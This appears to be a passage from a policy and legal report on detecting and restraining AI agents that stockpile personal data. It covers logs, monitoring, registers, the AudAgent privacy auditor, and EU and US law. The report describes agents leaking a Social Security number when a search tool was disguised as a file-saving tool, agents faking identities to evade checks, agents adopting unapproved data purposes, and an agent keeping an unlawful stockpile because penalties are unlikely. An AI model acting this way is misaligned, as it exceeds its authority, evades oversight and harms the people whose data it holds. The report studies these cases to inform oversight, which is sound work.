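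The design protects privacy well but could make accumulation harder to detect. The workshop calls its identifiers "pairwise", which in existing identity standards means that each counterparty gets a different one. Two data brokers comparing records therefore could not tell that they had sold to the same buyer. Only the registry could add up an owner's purchases. Because a growing stockpile may not have harmed anyone yet, the registry would need permission to do this before any harm occurs, even if it kept the owner's name secret.

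### Activity logs and real-time monitoring

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. Chan and colleagues consider it best suited to enforcing clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools or a limit on usage. It could also flag an agent that gains unusual influence, for example through very large transactions or by running many other agents, and pause it until the user approves. Banks already suspend accounts this way when they suspect fraud.

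This kind of monitoring doesn't require a stored log, so it appeals to companies with confidential data. But a monitor with no memory would assess the September survey without taking the other three datasets into account. It would need to keep at least a running total for each owner.

Activity logs can help detect accumulation across transactions because they record what went into an agent and what came out. They have to outlast the agent, because a user may replace it with another that has the same instructions and memory, and an investigator would then have to join the two logs. In practice, logs may not be kept long enough to reveal a pattern that took nine months to form. Chan and colleagues found that some cloud companies offered business customers a service without logging, and that Google's version still kept records for 72 hours.

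Financial markets offer a precedent for combining records. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. A trader can't hide a large position just by using several brokers.

### What identity systems already do

Much of this is possible today inside one company. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that existing standards work well when one organisation controls both the agents and the tools. The main standard is OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. Microsoft and others sell systems that give agents their own identities and manage their permissions.

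The main weakness is that agents often act under their user's identity, so a log may name the catering manager when it was the agent that opened a file. South recommends "on-behalf-of" access, which identifies both the agent and the person who authorised it. Chains of agents are harder to handle because there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions each time one agent passes work to another. Agents that control a web browser directly can bypass these checks.

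Legal scholars disagree about how much is missing. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary client-server software, in which one program must ask another for data or services, already addresses several concerns about AI agents, and arguably does so better than the law disciplines human agents. A server can refuse a request whatever the agent intends. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply in effect that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. Desai and Riedl have the stronger case when only one company's files are involved. But the group's four datasets came through different companies' systems, so no single server handled all four requests.

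Companies say they want better records. Elsayed and Jones report a survey in which 76.1% of executives rated clear audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents. Almost all the specialists they interviewed wanted to start with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. These answers don't show how many companies keep such an inventory.

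### Registers modelled on company registers

Employers usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that these methods may fail with AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible. Company registers are an obvious model, since a company is also an artificial actor that others must identify before they can trade with it or sue it.

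Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration.

| Level | What the owner does | What registration provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Registers the agent | A unique identifier |
| Standard | Registers the agent with a defined set of attributes | Legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive |
| Full | Also posts a bond and adopts a contract for resolving disputes | Money and a procedure for settling claims |

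Werbach hopes that the legal protections, and an insurance market that could use the records, will attract owners without a government mandate. The register would run on a blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls. Arbel and colleagues prefer to extend the state registers that already handle companies, so that they also list "A-corps", which people would own and AI agents would run. *How to Count AIs* describes blockchain's distinctive features as "if anything, a detriment".

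Voluntary registration is a weak way to find people who are stockpiling data, because owners with something to hide may forgo the legal protection that registration gives honest businesses. Most of these registers would also list agents rather than what the agents have acquired. Blycha and colleagues instead propose registering datasets as well as AI systems, and tying both to identified people or companies. Their scheme comes closest to recording a group's total holdings, but it would require far more reporting.

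These registers are still proposals. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recommends registering both advanced models and autonomous agents. Fortune (2026) published the case for a Delaware proposal to create an "artificial intelligence company", and Argentina's Congress is considering a similar bill. *A critical and timely question* (Dyson) describes a bid to run the internet's ".agent" domain as a register with "Know Your Agent" checks. Even if the bid succeeds, the register would cover only agents whose owners choose a .agent address.

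### Comparing an agent's data flows with a privacy policy

Registers identify the owner, but someone still has to check what the agent does with data. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a working prototype that compares the data moving through an agent with a written privacy policy.

Several language models first read the policy and turn it into entries with five parts: the type of data, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who else receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps an entry only if enough models agree on it. If each of M models is right with probability a, and m of them support an entry, the probability that the entry is correct is

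1 / [ 1 + ((1 − a)/a)^(2m − M) ]

If four models are each right 80% of the time and three of them agree, their shared answer has a 94% chance of being right. This assumes that the models make independent mistakes. They were probably trained on similar text, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

While the agent works, AudAgent inspects what the agent exchanges with its user and with outside services. When it finds personal data, it records where the data came from, whether the task used them, who received them and how much time has passed since collection. It then follows each type of data through the stages the policy allows, such as collection, use and disclosure. If an email address goes to a service the policy doesn't cover, AudAgent can warn the user or block the transfer.

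Its results depend on how well it recognises personal data. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 100 samples from each of two datasets.

| Dataset | Share of detections that were correct | Share of personal data found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promptfoo | 86% | 75% |
| Presidio-research | 64% | 52% |

AudAgent missed a quarter of the personal data in one dataset and nearly half in the other, so a running total based on its detections would be much too low.

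AudAgent did better with a specific rule. Zheng and colleagues asked four agents, built on 2025 or earlier models, to handle a US Social Security number. All four refused to put it into a web search. When the search tool was disguised as a tool for saving files, only the GPT-4o agent refused outright. The DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. With a rule against collecting or disclosing these numbers, AudAgent blocked every such attempt. In a separate timing test, it added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to tasks that took two to four seconds, plus about 3.7 seconds at startup.

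AudAgent would still miss the accumulation in the grocery group, because it checks compliance within a single task. It updates how long an agent has kept data only when the data reappear in the traffic it monitors, so if an agent saved a customer list and left it untouched for a year, AudAgent would record no breach. Because privacy policies are often too vague to rule anything out, AudAgent checks purpose only by whether the task used the data. That could expose a loyalty form that collects contacts nobody uses, but not four datasets that each serve their task. To detect the accumulation, an operator would have to save the findings from every task and add them up.

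### Who would hold the records

No single organisation currently has all the information needed to detect accumulation. Many agents run on another company's service, and that company can see all their inputs and outputs.

| Who holds the records | What they cover | What they miss | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator | Its own agents, accounts and files | Data that suppliers keep | Possible with current tools |
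| The agent's host | Everything the agent receives and sends through the service | Agents on other services | In use, but some customers opt out |
| Data sellers and tool providers | Their own transactions | The buyer's other sources | In use |
| Cloud computing companies | Large deployments of agents | Small deployments on private machines | Proposed as oversight |
| An independent or public register | Which owner is behind each agent | Data deals, unless owners report them | Proposed |

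For the grocery group, the owner is best placed to start checking, because they can demand records from all three businesses. A regulator worried about the owner would also need the sellers' records, since the owner could leave a purchase out of the group's records. Shared identity and registration systems would connect these records, but *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes such systems as "currently missing".

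### Why most flagged deals would be innocent

Worrying patterns are probably rare, so even with complete records, most of the deals a detector flags could be ordinary. Suppose a regulator sees 100,000 data deals a year, 50 of which belong to a worrying pattern, and uses a detector that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The detector would flag 45 of the worrying deals and 1,999 ordinary ones, so only 45 of its 2,044 flags, or about 2.2%, would be correct.

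Now suppose the same deals come from 5,000 owners, ten of whom are of concern. A detector with the same error rates classifies each owner's whole record. It finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 4,990.

| | Judging each deal | Judging each owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Cases of concern | 50 | 10 |
| Real cases flagged | 45 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1,999 | About 100 |
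| Share of flags that are real | 2.2% | About 8% |

Grouping deals by owner helps because it reduces the number of ordinary cases more than the number of cases of concern. There are 20 deals for every owner, but only five deals of concern for every owner of concern, so the share of cases that are of concern rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. Grouping doesn't reduce the reading much, since 109 owners with 20 deals each have 2,180 deals. But the investigator reads each owner's deals together, and can notice that four small datasets describe the same people.

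The improvement depends on how the regulator combines flags from individual deals. If it flagged an owner whenever the first detector flagged any one of the owner's 20 deals, a third of ordinary owners would be flagged by chance, which is about 1,660 false alarms. Requiring at least three flagged deals works better. If the detector's mistakes are independent, only about 35 ordinary owners would reach three, along with nearly all of the ten that matter, so more than one in five flagged owners would be a real case.

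Mistakes are rarely independent, though. A market research company buys personal data every week for good reasons, and the detector might flag it every time. The regulator would have to compare each owner with similar businesses, so it would need to record what kind of business each one runs.

The regulator also has to know which deals belong together. An owner could spread five purchases across five subsidiaries that each make only one deal, so none of them could reach three flags. Grouping the deals therefore requires a consistent label for the owner, up-to-date links to its subsidiaries and suppliers, and records that go back far enough. Even a correct flag doesn't show why an owner is accumulating data.

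### Monitoring collects sensitive data too

The most obvious objection to a system for detecting data stockpiles is that it would have to stockpile data itself. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, if agents do much of what people used to do, records about agents reveal nearly as much as records about their users. Agent records may also be easier to collect, because a few companies run most of the agents. A government or a large company hosting agents could use these records for surveillance.

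Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail people can see and how many records they can open. A regulator could start with summaries like those suggested for the shops' own log, and see the phone numbers only in an investigation, after showing an independent reviewer why it needs them.

This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Somebody has to match the files person by person to learn whether 1,870 entries describe 1,870 different people or only 490. The records would also reveal what each company buys, which its competitors would like to know. It therefore makes sense to require detailed reports only for large or sensitive collections, as financial regulators do with large traders.

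### Agents can withhold their identifiers

An agent can browse a website as if it were a person, and the agent's owner can run a downloadable model on a private machine without any host. Chan and colleagues propose that banks, websites and other services refuse risky requests from agents that lack a trusted identifier. They admit that agents might respond by imitating people or faking identity documents.

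*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) observes that much safety research tries to change how agents behave. An agent's identifier is useful partly because other people can check it even when that effort has failed. This works only if enough of them insist on seeing it.

Missing identifiers matter less when data is bought than when it is collected for free. A broker selling a file on 40,000 households needs a customer to sign a contract and pay, and can ask for the company's name whether or not an agent placed the order. If the shop agent copies customer reviews from public websites, there may be no contract or payment, and its visit may look like anyone else's.

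### The case for open access by agents

If websites are allowed to turn away agents without approved identifiers, they may also turn away agents that threaten their profits. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Such an agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges or make it easier to leave a dominant platform. Platforms have a financial reason to keep these agents out because, as JOLT Digest notes, agents are largely immune to the advertisements that pay for much of the web.

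Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agents, and a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction. Pattison and colleagues see a standard emerging under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform, which would effectively give the platform a veto. In March 2026 a court temporarily allowed Perplexity's agents back on Amazon.

Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and whom they act for, and platforms to disclose how they treat agents. Where a person could use a site anonymously, an agent would by default show only that somebody had authorised it. Platforms could restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, using the least restrictive means that works. Acceptable reasons include preventing fraud or server overload and protecting third parties' privacy, but not protecting a platform's competitive position.

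Critics reply that open access would help companies that copy websites in bulk to train AI models. By one estimate, at its peak in 2025 this copying generated as much as 32 times the traffic of agents acting for users. Pattison and colleagues answer that an agent which collects training data for its developer while running a user's errand has exceeded its authority, so platforms may block it. They also accept that current law mostly favours the platforms, and look to new legislation. US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on access for agents in June 2026.

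Their argument rests partly on the claim that AI agents gain no private benefit from what they read for their users. A human delegate might enjoy a newspaper without paying for it, but an agent wouldn't otherwise have been a customer. The claim fits an agent that finds a recipe and forgets it, but not one that keeps everything it reads for a later purpose. A website can't tell from a single visit which kind of agent it is dealing with.

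The records described above could make a narrower restriction possible. A recipe site could let any identified agent read recipes for its user, but limit how many user profiles one owner's agents can collect in total in a year. The shop agent could still plan next week's offers, but it couldn't copy the site's user list a few hundred profiles at a time.

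## Using the law to block or undo an acquisition

The owner of the three shops can cancel a purchase or delete a file without asking anyone, but sometimes the owner is the one who wants the data. To block or undo an acquisition, shoppers, competitors and regulators need a law that covers it, applies early enough and allows a useful order. Whether such a law exists depends heavily on where the shops are.

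| Acquisition | EU law | US law | Orders available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty app | Data protection law, before launch | Consumer protection law, once the company has misled people | Stop collecting; delete the data and any models built on them |
| Cameras | Data protection law, before installation or a software change | Some states' biometric laws, before a face scan | Turn off recognition; delete images; pay damages |
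| Household file | Data protection law, at purchase and for as long as the shops keep it | Data-broker laws, which mostly bind the seller | Delete the file; stop the marketing |
| Recipe app | Data protection law; merger review for much larger companies | The app's own privacy promises; merger review for large deals; security review for foreign buyers | Block or reverse the deal; restrict how the buyer uses the data |

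### Who answers for a purpose the agent chose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in a similar form after leaving the EU, places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. This definition is harder to apply when an agent makes that decision. For example, if the shops collect email addresses to send receipts, and the agent starts using them to work out which shoppers have changed jobs, no person chose that second purpose.

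Regulators hold organisations responsible for what their agents do. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report, states that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. A company may not fully control an agent's behaviour, but it decides whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to tolerate. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026 by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats an agent as a means of processing data and its degree of autonomy as the controller's design decision. A company whose agent books business trips should ask the same questions it would ask if an office assistant or a travel agency did the job with the same data. The AEPD also accepts that an agent can add new purposes for processing data, so a company that introduces one into an existing process has to review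 its compliance again.

Responsibility is less clear when several companies supply parts of the system. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the roles of controller and processor need specific analysis when an agent acts autonomously. Under the GDPR, a processor handles data on a controller's behalf, but it becomes a controller if it starts deciding what the data is used for. If the company hosting the shop agent used shoppers' messages to improve its own products without the owner's instructions, it would be responsible for that use as a controller.

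Courts have sometimes rejected the defence that a machine, not the company using it, was responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that the general law of negligence requires a company to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it will happen, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk the company took on by deploying it.

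A company might instead compare its agent to a rogue employee. In 2014 an auditor with a grudge against the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than doing his job. If courts applied this reasoning to agents, operators would be least likely to be liable when their agents' aims had least to do with the business. The ICO's position rules out this defence, because something that isn't a legal entity can't be held responsible. But the ICO's report is not formal guidance, as A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out, and a court could disagree.

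### The shop case under the GDPR

Purpose limitation and data minimisation apply to all four steps, whatever the size of the business. The ICO's application of these principles to agents comes close to a ban on stockpiling. It says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in the future.

For the loyalty app, the law applies before launch. A company that expects a high risk to people must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, in which it describes the planned processing, judges whether it is necessary and sets out the risks and safeguards. If the risk remains high, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. Tracking the phones of 4,000 shoppers would probably require an assessment, and the owner would have to justify using data on where shoppers spend the night to order lettuce. An assessment covers only the uses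 somebody has thought of, so the owner has to revise it when the agent finds a new use.

Shoppers' consent wouldn't justify collecting the contact list, because a shopper can agree to share their own location but can't consent on behalf of their friends. Data minimisation also still applies to people who did consent.

The AEPD applies the same principles to an agent's memory. Designs range from a single large store, where the agent can use anything, to a separate memory for each purpose, case and user, so that a password supplied for one purpose isn't available for another. The AEPD also expects designers to let people see, correct and erase what the memory holds about them. It warns that a language model serving several parts of a business may keep logs from all of them, which could become a stockpile even if the working memories are separate.

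People-counting cameras raise few problems if they discard the images immediately. The GDPR allows companies to use biometric data to identify people only under strict conditions, such as explicit consent, so the cameras' owner would need to reassess the system before installing any update that adds facial recognition. Similar conditions apply to health data that a system infers, such as that a customer is pregnant. The ICO wants organisations to assess in advance whether an agent might make such inferences.

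After buying the household file, the shops would normally have a month to tell the people in it that they hold the data, where they got them and why. At $1 a letter, writing to 40,000 households would cost $40,000, or two months of the agent's budget. The law exempts notices that would take disproportionate effort, but a company that bought the records to send people advertising would struggle to argue that sending them a notice is too much effort. Anyone in the file could also object to direct marketing, and the shops would have to stop sending it to them.

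Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Their powers to ban processing and order erasure are more useful for stopping data accumulation.

The EU's AI Act adds little here because it regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans emotion recognition at work, with narrow exceptions, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. An ordering agent that hoards customer files isn't on the Act's main list of high-risk uses. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the new timetable, the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

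### Pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR. On 21 October the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that some data that could identify a person would no longer count as personal. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states rejected this and kept the existing definition. Under that definition, a broker couldn't take the household file outside the law just by replacing names with codes that the buyer could easily reverse.

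A proposed article on AI is more contentious. The campaign group noyb reads it as presuming that companies have an overriding "legitimate interest" in using personal data "in the context of AI", even data about people who were never their customers. The Council's text refers to people's right to object and companies' duty to take appropriate measures, but noyb argues in *AI* that both would apply anyway. White describes the same part more neutrally, as clarifying the legal ground for using personal data in AI training and the need for safeguards.

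In *AI*, noyb also says that companies could use the data with virtually no restrictions. That may be an overstatement, because a legitimate interest gives a company a legal basis for using data but doesn't remove its separate duties of purpose limitation and data minimisation. Even so, the shop agent arguably does all its work in the context of AI, which would make it easier for the owner to defend the data the agent collects.

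None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree its position before negotiations with the Council can start, and its talks have stalled. *Digital Omnibus*, published by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv on 7 December 2026, reports that a split within the largest political group paused the talks.

### Promises and size limits in US law

Many US privacy laws let a company collect data first and leave people to object later. *Somebody's Watching You* (2026), by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, says the California Consumer Privacy Act lets businesses collect, use and sell personal information as they see fit unless a consumer opts out of sale and sharing. This slightly overstates businesses' freedom, because the Act also requires collection and use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purpose. But the committee is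 right that opting out won't work as a main defence. It cites a study of 709 volunteers, which found that 186,892 companies had shared the volunteers' data with Facebook, an average of 2,230 per person.

In 1972, California voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution. Supporters had argued in the ballot materials that it would stop government and business from "collecting and stockpiling unnecessary information about us" and from misusing information gathered for another purpose. But the state's detailed privacy rules still depend mostly on people finding out who has their data.

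Size limits exclude many small firms from state privacy laws. The California Act covers a business if it has annual revenue above about $26.6 million, buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. Three grocery shops with a file on 40,000 households could fall below all three limits. Maryland's newer law generally applies from 35,000 consumers, so buying the file could bring the shops under it. The Maryland law limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for a product or service that the consumer requested, and most people in the file have not requested one from the shops.

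The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices by businesses of almost any size. In 2024 it settled a case against InMarket, whose apps included one for shopping rewards and one for shopping lists. The apps asked for users' location for their own features, but didn't tell users that InMarket would combine it with other data to target advertising. The FTC banned InMarket from selling precise location data. It also ordered the company to delete the location data it had collected and any products built from it, unless it obtained consent or made the data non-sensitive.

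The FTC's reasoning would cover a loyalty app that asks for location to offer discounts and then tracks shoppers to their homes. That reasoning would be much harder to apply if the privacy policy accurately disclosed the tracking, and the agent may write the policy itself. Sometimes enforcement starts from how a company uses the data instead. The committee describes a $5 million settlement between Target and the City of San Diego over an algorithm that changed a television's price once a customer entered the car park.

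People listed in the household file can use California's Delete Act to send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. A broker must pass the request on to contractors that handle data for it, but doesn't have to pass it on to customers who have already bought a copy. If the shop agent bought the file in July, a request in September would remove the person from the broker's next edition but not from the shops' database.

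US law treats cameras most strictly when they recognise faces. Illinois requires written consent before a company scans someone's face, and people can sue for $1,000 each if the company was negligent. If the shops scanned 4,000 regular customers without consent, they could owe $4 million. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

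### Merger review and the recipe app

Buying the recipe app is the only one of the four steps that involves acquiring a company, and competition authorities can sometimes block such a deal before it closes. The European Commission reviewed Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. Facebook told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically, and the Commission cleared the deal. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, and in 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million. The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price and didn't affect the clearance.

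This case shows that a review can fail when it relies on the buyer's stated plans. Facebook's answer was misleading when it gave it, but even if an agent's operator answered truthfully during the review, the agent could find a new use for the accounts two years later.

The Commission relied less on stated plans when it reviewed Google's purchase of Fitbit in 2020. Google agreed not to use European users' health data from Fitbit devices for advertising for ten years, and to store the data separately from its advertising data. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can extend the advertising commitment for up to ten more years. Conditions like these still apply if the plans of the buyer or its agent change.

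EU law also limits how a dominant company combines data it already has. Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook to stop merging data from its different services and from other websites without users' consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may take a breach of the GDPR into account when deciding whether a company has abused a dominant position. The court also held that a company's dominance is relevant to whether its users' consent is freely given.

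The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, to get consent for much of this combining. They must also tell the Commission about planned takeovers of digital or data-collecting businesses, even those too small for merger review. But notification doesn't give the Commission power to block a deal. Dinneen and Vagle add that the Act's list of regulated platform services leaves out AI services.

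US competition law offers less protection. As Dinneen and Vagle explain, the Sherman Act targets companies that exclude rivals, not those that exploit customers. When a company demands data from its customers, it isn't yet competing with them, so they have no claim. When it later uses the data to enter their market, courts are likely to see its entry as increasing competition. European law can treat the exploitation as an offence, but proceedings may take years, and companies often keep their promises only in part.

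Most merger review rules would also not cover the recipe app deal because the companies are too small. The EU's main test is met only if the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million. In the US, companies generally don't have to report a deal worth less than about $134 million. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice stopped the Commission from reviewing smaller deals referred by countries that had no power to review them under their own law.

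Privacy and consumer rules can apply to small deals that merger law doesn't cover. In 2015 Bavaria's data protection authority fined both the seller and the buyer of an online shop for unlawfully transferring customers' email addresses. In the US, the failing toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell its customer list in 2000 despite a promise never to share it. The FTC sued, and a Disney subsidiary later paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. If the recipe company made a similar promise to its 300,000 account holders, that promise could be a bigger obstacle for the shop agent than any merger rule.

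### Data deals as a security risk

Security law comes closest to treating lawful data acquisition as a danger in itself. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in two stages, in 2016 and 2018, for about $245 million. Nobody had shown that the purchase was fraudulent or harmed competition. But Grindr held users' messages, locations and HIV status, which a foreign government could use for blackmail. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, pressed Kunlun to sell its stake, which it did in 2020 for about $608 million.

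Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also covered deals that don't involve buying a company. It bans or restricts deals that give "countries of concern", including China and Russia, or people and companies linked to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. The limits vary with the type of data.

| Type of data | The rule applies above | In the shop case |
| --- | --- | --- |
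| Precise location | 1,000 devices | The loyalty app, with 4,000 phones |
| Face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | The cameras, if they recognised regular customers |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people | The household file, if it includes either |
| Linked identifiers, such as an email address with a phone's advertising number | 100,000 people | The recipe app, with 300,000 accounts |

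Companies must add up deals between the same two parties over 12 months, so a seller can't avoid the rule by selling one file in ten parts. The rule also covers anonymised or encrypted data, because a capable government might be able to identify the people in it. It applies without proof that the recipient plans to misuse the data.

The rule is otherwise well suited to the problem of AI stockpiling, but whether it applies depends on who gets the data. It would be relevant if the shop agent ran on a Chinese company's servers, since the contract could give that company access to shoppers' data. It doesn't cover an American company's agent that buys the same records and keeps them in the US, however many it collects. A similar rule for AI agents would need another trigger, such as the total amount of sensitive data that one owner's agents can access.

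### What an order can undo

A court or regulator that discovers an unlawful stockpile of data can stop access to it, order its deletion or force a sale. Stopping access is the fastest of these. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data with immediate effect, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. A sale only changes who controls the data afterwards. According to Reuters, Kunlun had already given engineers in Beijing access to Grindr's database before it sold the app.

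Deleting the original data may also not be enough if the company has already trained a model on them. The photo app Ever led some users to believe that it applied facial recognition only if they turned it on, and it kept photos from deactivated accounts. In 2021 the FTC ordered its maker, Everalbum, to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models or algorithms built with the data.

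The orders prevented the companies from keeping the benefit of data they should never have had. But both were settlements, and neither involved a large general-purpose model. Dinneen and Vagle expect that a judge would usually find it disproportionate to order the deletion of an entire frontier model, though forced royalties might be possible. However, the European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that authorities might order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed data if lesser measures weren't enough.

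Companies find it hard to remove only the unlawful data because training spreads the influence of each record across many of the model's internal numbers, or weights. The surest method is to train the model again without the data. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2019. The developer splits the training data into S parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing one record then means retraining only one model. If k records are spread at random, the expected share of models to retrain is

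1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

With 20 parts, removing one record means retraining 5% of the models. Removing ten means retraining about 40% on average, and removing 100, over 99%. The method therefore works well when a few people withdraw consent, but not when a court rules that an entire household file was unlawful, unless the developer had kept that file in one part. Other methods adjust a finished model so it stops reproducing certain information, but a developer may struggle to prove the information is gone.

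This problem is easy to exaggerate in the shops' case. The AEPD points out that agents normally "learn" by storing information in a separate memory, rather than by retraining their language model. The owner can search and erase that memory. The agent's sales forecast may come from a small model that the shops could retrain in minutes. Only data that reached the developer and was used to train a later version of its large model would be difficult to remove.

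### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers see no need for a special law on data-seeking agents. *How to Count AIs* cites Jack Balkin's argument that the law doesn't treat AI systems as bearing rights or responsibilities, so the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people. On this view, if the shops let an agent buy a household file, the shops are the buyers, and a regulator can order the file deleted whatever the agent's purpose. This view is largely right for personal data in the EU, though existing law would still miss some acquisitions.

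Privacy law doesn't cover supplier prices, hourly visitor counts or a rival's orders unless they relate to identifiable people. Trade secret law may protect some of these, but Dinneen and Vagle note that the owner of a secret must identify it specifically. Often the value lies in a large collection of ordinary facts. The EU's Data Act covers part of this gap by allowing the maker of a connected device to use non-personal data from it only under a contract with the user. Dinneen and Vagle suggest a broader rule for AI providers, based on US telecoms law, under which phone companies need a customer's consent to use, for their own marketing, what they learn from carrying that customer's calls.

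Valid consent leaves a bigger gap in legal protection in the US than in Europe. An agent could offer shoppers $10 off their next purchase, explain truthfully that it will track their phones for five years, and sign up thousands of people. The GDPR would still require the shops to show that they need five years of location data. In the US, many shoppers' only protection would be their choice whether to sign up.

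Merger law everywhere has a gap for small deals, because authorities judge size by turnover or price rather than by what the buyer could learn. The Justice Department's practice of totaling deals over 12 months could be a model. But it combines only deals between the same two parties, so it would miss the grocery group's four small datasets, which came from different sources.

A company is liable for an incompatible use of data even if no person chose the purpose, so the problem is more one of proof than of responsibility. An inspector has to find the use, and a manager may honestly give a lawful purpose for every file because they don't know about any other. Rules that depend on what somebody knew are even weaker. The Commission's case against Facebook relied partly on what Facebook's staff had known in 2014, and it is unclear how the Commission would have argued the case if only an AI agent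 had held that information.

### Agents as companies and as litigants

*How to Count AIs* argues that human liability is insufficient, because an agent working for long periods without supervision may do harm that no person knew about in time to prevent. It proposes agent-run "A-corps" that could hold property, make contracts and be sued in their own names. An A-corp's human owners would give a digital certificate to a managing agent, which could pass limited permissions to others. No contract or payment would be legally valid without the certificate, so every purchase would be traceable to identifiable people.

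The paper also predicts that A-corps will become easier to deter. A managing agent would avoid lawsuits that might make it lose money and computing power, and would share control only with agents that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would run out of money, and the survivors would act consistently enough for fines to influence them.

The certificate would help with data acquisition, because a court would know who had bought the household file. The argument about deterrence is weaker. It relies on agents valuing resources, which is the same tendency that makes stockpiling a worry, and an A-corp would give agents a company in which to build up data. Damages also deter only if somebody notices the harm. If a stockpile is worth $50,000 to an A-corp that faces a 5% chance of paying $200,000, the expected penalty is $10,000, so a calculating agent would keep the data. Dinneen and Vagle make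 the same point about breaches of contract, and suggest statutory damages to raise the cost.

An A-corp could also revive the rogue-employee defence. If it became the controller of the household file, the owner of the shops could argue that another legal entity had bought the file. Under the proposal, human owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The ICO takes the stricter position that an organisation remains responsible for how its agents use data. Lawmakers could prevent this defence by keeping the human owners liable for an A-corp's data protection duties.

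In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers agents that use the law as well as obey or break it. In one example, a startup founder instructs a team of agents and leaves them unsupervised, and one of them signs a contract for non-public market data. If the seller doesn't deliver, the agent might sue to enforce the contract or demand a refund, although Kolt acknowledges significant legal obstacles. If courts allowed such suits, litigation could become another way for agents to get data. A broker who became worried about an agent's plans after signing a contract might still deliver the data to avoid being sued.

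Contracts can also limit what a buyer does with data, and a seller can enforce these limits without waiting for a regulator. Suppose the broker's contract allows the shops to use the household file for one mailing and requires them to delete it within 90 days. Brokers commonly plant a few decoy addresses in such lists. If a second offer reached one of those addresses, the broker would have evidence of a breach and could sue without having to prove why the agent kept the file.
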